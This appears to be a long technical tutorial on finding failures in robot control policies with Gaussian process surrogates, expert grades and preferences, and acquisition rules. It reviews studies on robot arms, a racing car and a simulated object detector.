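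$$P(\text{acceptable}\mid f) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{b_2-f}{\tau}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{b_1-f}{\tau}\right)$$

"Good" covers everything below b₁ and "careless" everything above b₂. If the cutpoints b₁ and b₂ are 0 and 1, and τ is 0.5, a run of severity 0.75 has a 7% probability of being labelled "good", 62% "acceptable" and 31% "careless". The 31% is the failure probability for that severity.

The software estimates the spacing of the cutpoints from the labels, so nobody has to assume equal steps between grades. An "acceptable" label places the severity between two limits, whereas a pass only places it below one limit. The labels can therefore show that the search is close to the failure boundary before it has found a failure. This benefit shrinks if the expert uses the middle grade for every run they find hard to judge.

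### Preferences

For comparisons between runs, Chu and Ghahramani's preference model needs only the difference in severity. If a and b are two scenarios, the expert calls the run at a more careless with probability

$$P(a \text{ worse than } b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{f(a)-f(b)}{\sqrt{2}\,\tau}\right)$$

The factor √2 appears because both runs contribute noise. With severities of 0.75 and 0.25 and τ = 0.5, the expert judges the first run to be worse 76% of the time. To predict the answer for a new pair, Chu and Ghahramani use the difference between the posterior means and add the uncertainty about that difference to the noise. They fit the model with Laplace's approximation. The size of the matrix in this calculation depends on the number of distinct runs, not the number of comparisons, so all 190 pairs among 20 runs need only a 20-by-20 matrix.

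Adding 10 to every severity would leave the comparison probabilities unchanged, so the model still needs some grades. Grades and comparisons can share one severity function, and the software then multiplies the probabilities of all the grades and comparisons together. On the cup's form, a comparison adds little when one run was graded good and the other careless, and helps most when both got the same grade. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the errors are independent, which is doubtful when one expert gives both answers within a minute.

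The form also lets the expert answer "no clear difference". *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) covers such limits of discernibility, as well as choices based on several conflicting utilities. One way to model the limit is to set a minimum gap in severity, below which the expert usually sees no difference. Conflicting utilities would fit an expert who weighs spilled water against delay and finds neither the fast run nor the slow one better overall. A single severity value cannot represent this, because it always ranks one run as worse or makes them equal.

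### One surrogate per failure mode

In the third question on the form, experts score how much speed, route, grip and delay contributed to a fault. Each score can have its own surrogate with its own length scales. The surrogate for grip might depend mostly on where the cup stood at the start, and the one for route on what else was on the table. An engineer can then see which fault to expect in an untested scenario.

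Combining the surrogates into an overall probability takes another assumption. Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, face a similar problem with robots that have to satisfy several constraints. They fit one model per constraint and multiply the probabilities of satisfying each. For failure modes with probabilities pⱼ, this gives

$$P(\text{any failure}) = 1 - \prod_j (1-p_j)$$

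If three failure modes are independent and each has a probability of 0.1, the probability of at least one failure is 0.27. It is 0.1 if the modes always occur together, and 0.3 if no two ever do. High speed probably makes both spills and bad grips more likely. Including speed in x accounts for that, but a slippery cup that x does not describe would still make the two modes dependent.

Some failure modes are too rare to provide enough examples for a useful surrogate. Forty labelled runs might contain fifteen failures, of which only two involve the grip. It therefore seems best to base the overall failure probability on the grades and use the separate surrogates for each mode only for diagnosis.

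### Runs that end without a score

Sometimes a run stops before anyone can score it. If the arm's motors shut down halfway across the table, an expert who grades spills in millilitres has nothing to measure. Engineers often enter a large penalty in place of the missing score. Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2019), in *Classified Regression for Bayesian Optimization*, object that nobody knows beforehand how large the penalty should be. A completed run may later score worse than the penalty, which forces the engineers to redesign the cost function and perhaps start again.

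Their model uses only what a crash reveals, which is that the severity lies somewhere above a threshold c. For a completed run with a measured score y, the severity lies below c and close to y:

$$p(\text{observation}\mid f) = \begin{cases} \mathcal{N}(y;\, f, \tau^2)\;\mathbb{1}\{f \le c\} & \text{completed run}\\ \mathbb{1}\{f \ge c\} & \text{crashed run}\end{cases}$$

Here 𝒩 is the normal density. Expectation propagation again gives a normal approximation, and the probability of a crash at x is 1 − Φ((c − μ(x))/σ(x)). In one illustration, completed runs at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 have costs of 0.5, 2.0 and 1.0, and runs at 0.7 and 0.9 crash. The model predicts high costs around the two crashes, although nobody assigned costs to them.

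The software also estimates the threshold c. It needs a prior for c because the best-fitting threshold is infinitely high if the data contain no crashes, and infinitely low if they contain no completed runs. In the 2020 version, the prior starts at the worst score of any completed run.

Marco and colleagues tested that version on a four-legged robot that was learning to jump. If the motors drew too much current, the control boards shut them down and the robot crashed, leaving no current measurement. After 50 jumps, the model's estimate of the limit was 112 amperes for the summed peak currents of the eight motors. The best jump drew about 104 amperes and reached 0.78 metres, compared with 0.65 metres after earlier tuning by hand. The robot's true limit was unknown, but on artificial problems with a known threshold, the estimate was off by about 5% of the range.

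The same model can be used to avoid crashes, its original purpose, or to find them in a failure search. It is worth using only when completed runs have a continuous score. With the three grades, the tester can count a crash as "careless" instead. In either case, someone first has to check that the test was valid.

### What a probability of 0.6 can mean

The surrogate could predict a failure probability of 0.6 at some speed for different reasons. The robot may behave unpredictably and spill water in six runs out of ten. Every run may look the same, but six experts out of ten would call it careless. Or nobody may have tested the robot near that speed, so the prediction mostly reflects the prior.

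A probability of failure between 0 and 1 can reflect randomness in the robot's behaviour, disagreement among experts or a lack of data. Engineers can reduce the randomness by improving the robot's controller, and they can run more tests where data is lacking. Disagreement among experts requires clearer criteria, and more runs will not resolve it. Engineers cannot tell these causes apart from a single number, and the input to a surrogate may already combine them. Moss and colleagues let their method accept values between 0 and 1 in place of pass or fail, and say that such a value can represent confidence, distance from the failure boundary or randomness. In their demonstration it represents distance, so a value of 0.6 does not mean that six in ten runs fail.

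The uncertainty about the probability can at least show a lack of data. Letham and colleagues derive a formula for the probability's variance. In the probit model with v = 1 and no labels, every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely at each x, so the prediction is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.29. After many runs with evenly mixed labels, the prediction is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is close to zero. The logit construction is less helpful because its standard deviation on the logit scale depends only on where the tests were, so it is the same whether nearby labels agree or conflict.

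To separate the robot's randomness from disagreement between experts, the tester needs repeated labels. For example, the tester could run each of five scenarios three times and have two experts label all 15 recordings. Differences between runs of one scenario, judged by the same expert, suggest randomness in the robot, while differences between experts on the same recording suggest disagreement. Models of annotator error can refine this analysis. Apparent randomness may also come from something missing in x. If half the runs at 0.7 had an open laptop on the table and x contains only the speed, the surrogate will treat a consistent expert's labels as random.

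### Checking the predictions with few labels

If a surrogate is calibrated, about 80% of the runs it gives a 0.8 probability of failure will fail. High accuracy does not guarantee calibration. Moss and colleagues' surrogate correctly classified about 98% of the space after 90 tests on an artificial problem with two square failure regions. But failures filled only about 5% of that space, so predicting "pass" everywhere would have been about 95% accurate.

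The easiest way to check the predictions is to use the labels that the search collects anyway. The software stores each prediction before the expert sees the run, keeps it hidden from the expert, and compares it with the label afterwards. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. If the expert accepts the cup's run at 0.7, the logit construction scores 0.78 on it and the classifier 0.34, while a constant prediction of 0.5 would have scored 0.25. One label is too little evidence to judge a surrogate, but if the surrogate does no better than a constant prediction over 20 or 30 labels, it is not helping.

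This check can miss errors in the confident predictions, because acquisition rules often choose scenarios near the failure boundary, where predictions are close to one half. It helps to reserve about 20 scenarios, drawn at random from the range that matters, and keep their labels out of the fit. If their predicted probabilities of failure are all around 0.4, the tester should expect about eight failures, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. Ten failures would be consistent with those predictions, but 13 would suggest that the surrogate underestimates the probability of failure.

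Finer checks need more data than most experts can provide. A calibration curve with ten bins and 40 labels averages only four labels per bin, so it is mostly noise. Even with ten runs in a bin and a true failure probability of 0.8, six or fewer will fail about 12% of the time. Twenty random runs also can't distinguish a failure rate of one in a hundred from one in a thousand. For rare failures, the tester has to draw more tests from the suspicious regions and correct for the uneven sampling with importance weights.

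### Learning a rule instead

Engineers cannot briefly explain a Gaussian process's predictions. If they want a short explanation, they can instead use the labels to learn an explicit rule, such as "careless if the speed exceeds 0.75 or a person is within half a metre". Experts can check such rules directly, as the network engineer did with the seven rules in the study by Jodat and colleagues.

A rule about the scenario predicts the expert's verdict before the robot moves, as the surrogate does. Rules can also be written about the recording, to label a run afterwards in place of the expert, and temporal logic suits these well. The engineer might fix the form "whenever a person is closer than d, the speed stays below u" and use software to find the values of d and u that best separate the acceptable runs from the careless ones. The fitted rule is then a cost function learned from the expert's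 labels.

Such a rule can use only what the recording contains, so no choice of d and u will detect the finger in the water. With few labels, many rules also fit equally well. After the two labels at 0.2 and 0.8, every speed limit in between fits perfectly. A program that returns "0.5" does not show this range, whereas the Gaussian process gives a wide uncertainty there. If the fast runs all took place in dim light, a rule about lighting would fit as well as one about speed. An expert who reads the rule may notice the mistake, which is probably the rule's greatest advantage over a surrogate.

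The two approaches can also be combined. The mean function m(x) can encode a rule instead of being zero, and the Gaussian process then learns where the labels depart from that rule. For the cup, m(x) = 2(x − 0.5) encodes a mild belief that faster is worse. With the same two labels, this raises the logit construction's failure probability at full speed from 0.89 to about 0.985. The belief has to stay mild because a slope of 5 would give 1.06, which is not a valid probability.

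## Choosing the next test and the next label

Acquisition rules with different goals can choose very different tests from the same predictions, and some spend most of the expert's time on a failure the expert has already seen.

### Three rules with different goals

Moss and colleagues run three tests per round, each chosen by a different rule. Exploration picks the scenario with the most uncertain prediction. Boundary refinement looks for a predicted failure probability near one half. Failure sampling draws a scenario at random from the region where the surrogate predicts failure:

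$$x_{\text{explore}} = \arg\max_x\; \sigma(x)\,p(x)^{1/(\alpha t)}$$

$$x_{\text{boundary}} = \arg\max_x\; \big[\hat p(x)(1-\hat p(x)) + \lambda\sigma(x)\big]\,p(x)^{1/(\alpha t)}$$

$$x_{\text{failure}} \sim \mathbb{1}\{h(x)\ge 0.5\}\;h(x)\,p(x), \qquad h(x) = \hat p(x) + \lambda\sigma(x)$$

Here t is the round number, and α determines how quickly the operational distribution p(x) loses its influence on the first two rules. Early rounds therefore favour scenarios that are common in use, and later rounds treat all scenarios more equally. The product p̂(1 − p̂) is largest, at 0.25, when the predicted failure probability is one half. The weight λ, which Moss and colleagues set to 0.1, adds a small bonus for uncertainty.

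The cup example has two labels so far, at speeds 0.2 and 0.8, and uses the logit construction with a uniform p(x). Exploration picks 0 or 1 next, because the standard deviation is 0.742 at both ends and 0.733 in the middle. Boundary refinement picks 0.5. Failure sampling draws a speed between about 0.47 and 1, with a roughly 42% chance that it is 0.8 or above, where the expert would actually call the run careless.

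If the tester used only boundary refinement, they would try 0.5, which the expert would accept, and then 0.65 and 0.725, halving the remaining gap each time. This finds a single speed limit efficiently, but if the arm also shook at speeds below 0.1, the tests would never reveal it.

Moss and colleagues measured this weakness on their artificial problem with two square failure regions. They gave each combination of rules 90 tests and repeated the experiment five times.

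| Rules used | Share of tests that failed | Relative error in the estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Boundary refinement | 41% | 94% |
| Failure sampling | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 3.6% |

Boundary refinement found many failures but gave a nearly useless estimate of the failure probability, apparently because it kept returning to one of the two regions. Exploration alone estimated the probability almost as well as all three rules together, but only about four of its 90 tests failed, which would disappoint an engineer who wants examples to learn from. On the runway detector, the three rules together found 571 failures in 999 tests, whereas random draws from p(x) would have found about six.

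### Why searches repeat one failure

Many search tools use the upper-confidence rule from Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the maximum of a function in few evaluations. The rule picks the scenario with the highest μ(x) + βσ(x), where β is the weight on uncertainty. Applied to the cup's logit with β = 1, it picks a speed of about 0.85, close to the known failure at 0.8.

The rule picks this speed because, just above 0.8, the standard deviation rises much faster than the mean falls. The mean falls roughly in proportion to the distance from 0.8, while the standard deviation rises with the square root of that distance. A small step away from a known failure therefore always scores higher than the failure itself. After the expert calls the run at 0.85 careless, the rule picks 0.89, then 0.94 and 0.99, and then fills the gaps between these speeds. It would run 17 tests above 0.8 before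 trying a slower speed, 0.785. At two minutes per run, it would take the expert over half an hour to confirm that speeds above 0.8 are careless.

The rule is working as intended when it picks high speeds, because it is meant to find the worst run and the surrogate predicts that run there. A tester who wants to find the range of failures needs a different goal. Increasing β makes the rule explore more, but nobody knows in advance how large β should be, and a very large value makes the rule do nothing but explore.

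### Looking one label ahead

Exploration chooses a scenario based only on how uncertain the surrogate is there, and doesn't account for how much a test would reveal about other scenarios. In the cup example, the surrogate is almost equally uncertain at the middle and the ends of the range. But with the kernel used here, a test at 0.5 would change the predictions for scenarios between 0.2 and 0.8 and remove about 30% of the total variance across the range. A test at 1 would change only those between 0.8 and 1 and remove about 10%.

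Look-ahead rules take this into account by calculating how the surrogate would change after each possible answer. Letham and colleagues developed such rules for yes-or-no answers from people. For a candidate scenario x*, the software first predicts the probability P that the expert will call the run careless. It then considers a set of reference scenarios spread over the whole space. For each of these, it calculates the probability π that the scenario is on the passing side of the failure boundary, and what π would become after either answer. The candidate's score is the expected reduction in total uncertainty:

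$$\text{score}(x_*) = Q - \big[P\,Q_{\text{careless}} + (1-P)\,Q_{\text{acceptable}}\big], \qquad Q = \sum_q H(\pi_q)$$

The binary entropy H(π) = −π log₂ π − (1 − π) log₂(1 − π) is one bit when the surrogate's probability π is one half and zero when π is zero or one. Q is the sum of H(π) over the reference scenarios, and a subscripted Q is that sum after the corresponding answer.

Refitting a classifier for both answers to every candidate would take too long, since each fit needs an approximation. Letham and colleagues found a way to avoid this refitting for the probit model. Let Z be the joint probability that the expert calls the run at x* careless and that the reference scenario is on the passing side. Then π becomes Z/P after "careless" and (π − Z)/(1 − P) after "acceptable". Both are conditional probabilities, and software can compute Z quickly from a two-variable normal distribution.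 For example, if P and π are both 0.5 and Z is 0.15, π becomes 0.3 or 0.7, and its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.88 either way. The software usually chose the next test in less than a second.

The same formulas work with other measures of progress. One is the expected number of reference scenarios on the wrong side of the predicted boundary. Another is how much the answer would change the estimated size of the passing region, which Letham and colleagues call expected absolute volume change. Local versions consider only the effect at x*.

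Letham and colleagues compared eight strategies on three artificial problems, with two, six and eight inputs, repeating each run 280 times. One was quasi-random search, which spreads tests evenly without using the answers. With two inputs, every adaptive rule beat it, and some local rules were among the best. With eight inputs, the local rules did worse than quasi-random search. The entropy and volume rules, which both account for the whole map, did well on all three problems.

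The local rules failed because they kept testing extreme values. On the six-input problem, 99% of the local entropy rule's tests were near an edge of the space, compared with 80% for the version that used the whole map, 55% for the volume rule and 47% for quasi-random search. A surrogate is always uncertain at the edges, where it has neighbours on only one side. A few yes-or-no answers barely reduce that uncertainty, so a local rule keeps testing there.

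Another experiment, on human vision, used eight properties of an image that a person had to detect. One of the paper's authors answered 1,000 trials, and a model fitted to those answers then replaced the human in the comparison. The ranking was similar. But a simulated human doesn't get tired or change standards, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well the rules would work with a person who does.

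A simple boundary rule is probably good enough for one or two inputs. For a robot arm with 19 inputs, it seems wise to use a rule that uses the whole map and to compare it with quasi-random tests.

### Rewarding coverage of the failures

A look-ahead rule improves the map of passes and failures, but a tester may care more about collecting failures that differ from one another. Malkomes, Cheng and colleagues (2021) proposed expected coverage improvement in *Beyond the Pareto Efficient Frontier*, for engineers who want many different designs that all meet their requirements. In a failure search, the wanted scenarios are the failing ones. The tester chooses a radius r, and each test covers every scenario within that distance. A candidate's score is the amount of failing space that it would newly cover:

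$$\text{ECI}(x) = \int_{\substack{|x'-x|\le r\\ |x'-x_i|>r \text{ for all } i}} P(\text{failure at } x')\,dx'$$

The x_i are the scenarios already tested. A candidate right beside a known failure scores poorly because most of its surroundings are already covered.

With r = 0.1, the two tests of the cup cover speeds from 0.1 to 0.3 and from 0.7 to 0.9. The rule picks 0.6, which would cover 0.5 to 0.7 and scores 0.14. Any speed from 0.9 to 1 would newly cover only the top tenth of the range and scores 0.09. Once the expert accepts the run at 0.6, the rule runs one test in that top tenth, which leaves hardly any predicted failures uncovered. This is its only further test above 0.8, where the upper-confidence rule would have run 17.

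The radius sets how different two scenarios must be to count as separate finds. To combine speed, lighting and table height into one distance, someone must first decide how much change in each counts as a step. Even then, two scenarios far apart may fail for the same reason. If every failure above 0.8 is a spill at the first corner, covering that region more evenly won't reveal a bad grip.

Spreading tests out is also not enough without a prediction of where failures lie. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that always chose the candidate scene farthest from all earlier ones. On four robot control models, the rule raised the share of failing tests by at most 1.5 percentage points over random choice.

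Nguyen and Nguyen (2023), in *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms*, discourage repetition by changing the labels. Once their system has found enough similar failures to confirm a pattern, it relabels them as passes, so the surrogate becomes less likely to predict failures in that area and the search moves on. Because the relabelled data no longer show where the failures are, a tester who uses this method should keep the true labels and train a second surrogate on them to predict failures.

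### Choosing a run or choosing a recording

Under the rules so far, the tester chooses a scenario, runs the robot and gets a label. But running the robot and labelling the result can take very different amounts of time. On hardware, someone may need ten minutes to refill the cup and rearrange the table, and the expert then needs two minutes to watch, so the tester has to choose runs carefully. In simulation, a computer can produce 2,000 recordings overnight, but the expert can watch only 40 of them in 80 minutes, so the tester has to choose carefully which recordings the expert watches.

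For hardware, the cost of changing the setup can be part of the rule. Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, divide the expected information from a trial by the cost of switching to it:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{expected information gain}}{\lambda\,c_{\text{switch}} + 1}$$

If λ is 1 and moving to another task carries a penalty of 3 units, a trial there must be expected to yield four times as much information as one on the current setup. The measure of information also separates ignorance from randomness, because it is high where plausible versions of the surrogate make different predictions and low where they all predict even odds. Each choice leads to three trials, and one choice in ten is random. For the cup, this rule would lead to trials at several speeds on one table before anyone moved the laptop.

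When there are many recordings, the choice of which to label can depend on what happened during the run as well as on the scenario. Chia and colleagues propose a system that learns a rule for good behaviour from recordings and has a person label the ones it can't classify confidently. They argue that showing the expert an obvious crash wastes effort. If the learned rule is a temporal-logic formula, the best recordings to show are those with a score near zero, which barely satisfy or barely break it. Recordings that fit no cluster of similar runs are also worth showing. A delivery drone's speed may be safe on a sunny day and dangerous on a rainy night, so the system would look for a borderline flight in the rain.

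The framework Chia and colleagues propose can also use the expert's comments to generate new scenarios. If the expert mentions the distance to pedestrians and few recordings include pedestrians, the system generates scenarios with pedestrians at various distances. They have not yet tested the framework.

If the system shows the expert only recordings whose classification is uncertain, the expert will never see the finger in the water, because a rule about spills classifies that run as a success with high confidence. Spending perhaps a quarter of the viewing time on randomly chosen recordings would give the expert a chance to notice such failures, but would leave time for fewer borderline cases.

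Nguyen and Nguyen tested a method for choosing finished items. They used 15 collections of about 6,000 images, which a classifier had already labelled with error rates between 9% and 26%. A failure pattern was a group of at least ten misclassified images linked by similarity. The search selected 25 images at a time, and their true labels came from the stored data instead of human annotators.

| Method | Share of images labelled before the first pattern | Patterns found after labelling 20% |
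|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33% | 6% |
| Diversity only | 36% | 7% |
| Equal mix of diversity and predicted failure | 16% | 31% |
| Predicted failure only | 11% | 33% |

The improvement clearly came from predicting failures. Some diversity still helped on the hardest collections, where most errors belonged to no pattern. There, the search found the first pattern after 16% of the images with a weight of one quarter on diversity, compared with 22% using predicted failure alone.

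Even 11% of 6,000 images is about 660 labels, far more than the 40 recordings an expert might watch. The number is high partly because a pattern required ten confirmed errors. An engineer who can recognise a failure mode from two or three recordings would need fewer labels, especially if the expert also notes the cause.

### Choosing several tests at once

Experts usually prefer to watch a batch of recordings in one sitting, and a laboratory may run several robots at once. The highest-scoring candidates make a poor batch because they tend to be close together. For the cup, with candidate speeds 0.01 apart, the five speeds with the highest upper-confidence scores are those from 0.83 to 0.87.

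With the logit construction, the exploration problem is easy to fix because the software can update the standard deviation as soon as it chooses a test, before anyone labels the run. After choosing one end of the range for the cup, it would choose the other end and then 0.5.

Nguyen and Nguyen instead score the whole batch with a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favours sets of dissimilar items. It uses a matrix that combines the similarity between items with each item's predicted chance of failure, and a batch's score is the determinant of the submatrix for its items. If only similarity counts, two items with a similarity of 0.9 score 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, while two with a similarity of 0.1 score 0.99. Finding the best batch exactly is computationally intractable, so the software adds items one at a time and then tries swaps.

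Larger batches make the search less adaptive, because the expert's judgement of one recording cannot influence the choice of others in the same batch. With 40 labels, eight batches of five are probably better than two of 20. Moss and colleagues' combination of rules also suits small batches, since the tests in each round serve different purposes.

### When to stop

Most searches stop when the budget runs out. Böhme, Geethal and Pham (2019), in *Human-In-The-Loop Automatic Program Repair*, use this rule for software bugs. Their program shows the person who reported a bug the output for a new input and asks whether the bug occurs there. It attempts a repair only after a fixed number of questions. A fixed budget is easy to plan, and it prevents the tester from stopping early just because the results look good.

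The acquisition score can also show when further tests are no longer worthwhile. For the cup, expected coverage improvement drops almost to zero after two more tests. Boundary refinement narrows the speed limit to between 0.7625 and 0.8 after four more tests, which is precise enough if a difference of 0.05 doesn't matter. However, these scores come from the surrogate, so if it is overconfident, as the logit construction is with few labels, they will fall while there is still something to learn. It is safer to check the predictions on a few randomly chosen runs before stopping.

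A tester looking for new failure modes could stop after a long run of tests that reveals none. If the scenarios are drawn at random, the length of that run indicates how common unseen modes could still be. For example, if unseen modes accounted for 10% of all scenarios, the chance of missing them 29 times in a row would be below 5%. This calculation does not apply to tests chosen by an acquisition rule, because they may all come from a small part of the scenario space.

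### Active testing of robot arms in 2026

Several research groups have recently used surrogates to test models that control robot arms. Their results show how much testing a good choice of tests can save, although the verdicts in the two largest experiments came from a program rather than a person.

| Work | Tests | Reported gain | Source of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanwal and colleagues | 200 simulated runs per search, ten searches per method | Up to 65.3% of tests failed, compared with 35.6% at random | Program |
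| *ROBOGATE* | 20,000 spread evenly, then 10,000 near the failure boundary, all simulated | Accuracy measure (AUC) rose from 0.754 to 0.780 | Program |
| *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* | 2,331 real runs | 20 to 40 trials saved out of 100 | Probably a person |

Kanwal and colleagues had four models pick up one of seven objects. Their software generated random scenes, sorted them by distance from the scenes already tested, and ran the first one that a random forest predicted would fail. The random forest combined the votes of 150 decision trees. A second version gave each scene a weighted score for predicted failure and distance, and increased the weight on failure during the search. Nvidia's GR00T-N1.6 had the largest gain, with the 65.3% shown in the table. For π0, the share of failing tests rose from 54% to 74%. OpenVLA failed 95% of random tests,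 so the search had little room to improve. A tester might therefore start with about ten random runs and use a search algorithm only if failures are rare.

The paper reports that GR00T-N1.6's success rate dropped from 64.4% to 34.7%. The rate fell because the search chose harder scenes, not because the robot got worse, so neither figure shows how often the robot would fail in a kitchen. The check also covered only whether the arm grasped and lifted the object, so a search guided by it cannot distinguish good passes from the low-quality ones that Valle and colleagues found.

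*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) used a simpler approach. For each property, such as friction or mass, the software divided the range into ten bins and kept those in which the robot succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time. It then concentrated new tests where the remaining ranges overlapped. The AUC in the table is the chance that the risk model ranks a random failure as riskier than a random success. The improvement in AUC is hard to interpret because the second model had twice as much data from the same robot. The focused tests also covered 31.1% of the boundary zone, whereas Kim expected even sampling within the same ranges to cover about 40%. Binning each property separately may be too crude, since a heavy object can be manageable with good friction and impossible without it.

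Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, come closest to the expert's situation. They varied object position, table height and camera viewpoint, and collected more than 700 real runs for each of three tasks. Scores could fall between, for instance, 0 for complete failure and 10 for full success. They describe evaluation on hardware as manual and open to the evaluator's biases, so a person probably gave the scores.

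They compared several surrogates and acquisition rules. One rule minimises the remaining variance over the whole map, the quantity that favoured 0.5 for the cup. They aimed to predict performance everywhere, not to collect failures, and the saving is relative to random testing. If an expert watches each run for two minutes, 20 to 40 fewer trials would save 40 to 80 minutes, plus the time to reset the robot. The saving could be smaller with pass-or-fail labels than with their graded scores.

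## Expert-guided failure search tried on robot arms and simulated cars

Anjali Parashar, Chuchu Fan and others at MIT have built a complete failure search based on expert judgement and tried it on a robot arm and a simulated car. An earlier study used the same arm and task but scored the runs with a formula.

### Choosing hardware runs with a simulator

In *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024) wanted to predict where a real robot would fail from only 20 or 30 hardware runs. A simulator can find many failures without using up those runs, but it misses failures whose causes it doesn't model. Their method therefore uses the hardware runs mainly where the simulator predicts success.

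The software first simulates 900 evenly spaced scenarios without noise, then simulates them again with various amounts of noise in the robot's motion and sensing. It marks a scenario as risky if the robot fails without noise or fails at every noise level. Expert knowledge sets the highest noise level, which should match the disturbances the real robot meets.

The software chooses the first hardware runs from the remaining scenarios. It gives more weight to those in which the simulated robot passes through many different states, because such runs have more chances to reveal something the simulator lacks. The weighting is the same exponential one used in the simplest version of RADIUM, with coverage of states in place of cost. After sampling scenarios with these weights, the software groups them into as many clusters as there are runs and picks the scenario nearest the centre of each.

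The software fits a Gaussian process surrogate to the scores of these runs and the simulated scores of the risky scenarios. For each further hardware run, it divides the region that the surrogate predicts to be safe into clusters and tests the cluster centre farthest from all earlier hardware runs. The result either supports the prediction or shows where it is wrong. The upper-confidence rule would instead have kept returning to known failures.

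In the Push-T task, a UR3E robot arm uses a cylinder to push a T-shaped block onto a target. A diffusion policy controls the arm. This is a neural network trained on recorded demonstrations to turn random noise, step by step, into movements. A scenario consists of the block's two starting coordinates. The search was limited to 20 runs, ten in each phase.

The risk score was one minus the largest overlap between block and target during the run, and a score above 0.3 counted as a failure. The researchers say such a run has no overlap, but by their formula the block could still cover nearly 70% of the target. The formula would also give a risk score of zero to an arm that pushed the block fully onto the target and then off again. An expert watching these runs would notice both the partial overlap and the block leaving the target.

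The other robot was a small racing car following a winding path. Its scenarios varied the path's width and the car's speed, and the budget was 30 runs, 20 of them in the first phase. The risk formula combined the car's mean and maximum distance from the path with its smallest distance from the goal:

$$R = 20R_{\text{mean}} + R_{\text{max}} + 10R_{\text{final}}$$

A run failed if R reached 11.5. For example, distances of 0.3, 1 and 0.4 give a score of 11, which passes, but raising the last distance to 0.5 gives 12, which fails. The researchers used their judgement to set the weights and the threshold by hand, based on the values at which each term had led to failure. However, a score of 12 doesn't show whether the car drifted all the way or stopped short of the goal.

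They then compared the surrogate's predictions with 20 new, randomly chosen hardware runs for each robot.

| Correct predictions | Simulated data only | Simulated and hardware data |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, runs that failed | 11% | 89% |
| Arm, runs that passed | 91% | 82% |
| Car, runs that failed | 36% | 100% |
| Car, runs that passed | 100% | 100% |

The simulator missed so many of the arm's failures because it ignored the limits of the arm's reach, moving the cylinder around a plane with no arm attached. For the car, it left out sideways slip, and the real car began to fail at much lower speeds than predicted.

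The improvement is large, but the samples are small. The arm's percentages correspond to one and eight correct predictions out of nine failures, and eight out of nine is compatible with a true rate from 52% to almost 100%. The study also has no comparison with a surrogate trained on randomly chosen hardware runs. Because only two numbers describe each scenario, random runs might have done nearly as well, so the benefit may come from having any hardware data rather than from how the software chose the runs.

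No expert judged any run in this study. The demonstrations in the title of a workshop version, *Failure Prediction from Few Expert Demonstrations*, are runs of the real robot.

### Replacing the formula with expert scores

In their 2025 paper, Parashar and colleagues replaced the risk formula with an expert. The robot runs a scenario, and the expert scores how much each failure mode contributed to what went wrong. Bayesian inference then updates the surrogate with these scores, and an acquisition rule picks the next scenario. According to their summary of the work, the expert can be a person or a language model.

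Like expected coverage improvement, the acquisition rule rewards coverage. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) later described the aim of such a search as exploring uncertain scenarios while favouring outcomes that cover the critical failure regions.

Suppose the search has found that the arm spills the cup at a speed of 0.9, and the expert has given speed a 2 and grip a 0. Two untested scenarios are equally far from the earlier tests, but the surrogate predicts another speed failure in one and a grip failure in the other. A rule that only spreads tests across conditions ranks them equally, while a rule that also spreads tests across outcomes picks the predicted grip failure. The second rule's advantage depends on how well the surrogate predicts the scores. If no run has yet shown a grip failure, the surrogate has little basis for predicting one, and the search has to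 rely on varied conditions to find the first.

Parashar and colleagues tried the method on the Push-T robot arm, where failures came from joint limits and training data. They also tried it on the object detector YOLO in the CARLA driving simulator, where distance and bad lighting caused failures.

Scoring a failure mode partly means judging what would have happened otherwise, which testers can sometimes check. If the detector misses a distant car at dusk, the expert might blame both distance and lighting. The tester can repeat the scene in full daylight, then at dusk with the car close by. If the detector fails in both tests, either condition is enough on its own, and if it succeeds in both, only the combination causes the failure. On the arm, a recording of the joint angles would show whether a joint had reached its limit. Blaming the training data with confidence is harder, because the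 best check is to retrain the policy and see whether the failure disappears.

The published examples show that the search can find failures with different causes. They are weaker evidence that another expert would have found the same causes, or that the search needs fewer labels than simpler methods. Neither the abstract nor the project page says how many experts took part or how closely they agreed. A search that relies on one expert may appear to have found four kinds of failure where another expert would see two.

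A fair comparison of search methods needs the same expert to label every method's runs without knowing which method chose them. The expert has to label many runs because each method picks different scenarios. Three methods with 20 runs each, repeated five times, would produce 300 runs, or ten hours of labelling at two minutes per run. Using a language model to label the runs makes such a comparison practical, but if the model tends to report a lighting failure in every dark scene, the comparison will favour whichever method tests the most dark scenes.

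The group has published code to reproduce the results for CARLA and the simulated version of Push-T. Other researchers can use it to test how much the results change with a different judge. To do the same for the physical arm, they would need the same equipment, or at least the recordings.

### Failure modes missing from the list

A list of failure modes can make an unexpected failure look like a success. If the cup's form covered only speed, route, grip and delay, an expert who saw no fault in the grip itself would have to enter four zeros when the arm carried the cup slowly and steadily with a finger in the water. A perfect run gets the same scores, so the search would avoid similar scenarios.

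The overall grade on the form prevents this, since the expert can call the run careless before explaining why. A formula that measures the result can also register a failure before anyone knows the cause. In the 2024 study, the overlap score registered failures caused by the arm's limited reach, although the simulator had no such failure mode. The researchers then worked out the cause by examining the real robot.

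When experts discover a new failure mode partway through a search, they should score the earlier recordings for it too. Entering zeros for those runs would be wrong, because nobody was looking for the fault at the time. Reviewing 15 recordings at two minutes each takes about half an hour, which is probably less time than repeating even a few of the runs. This works only if the recordings capture the fault. For example, video of the table alone won't show that a joint had reached its limit.

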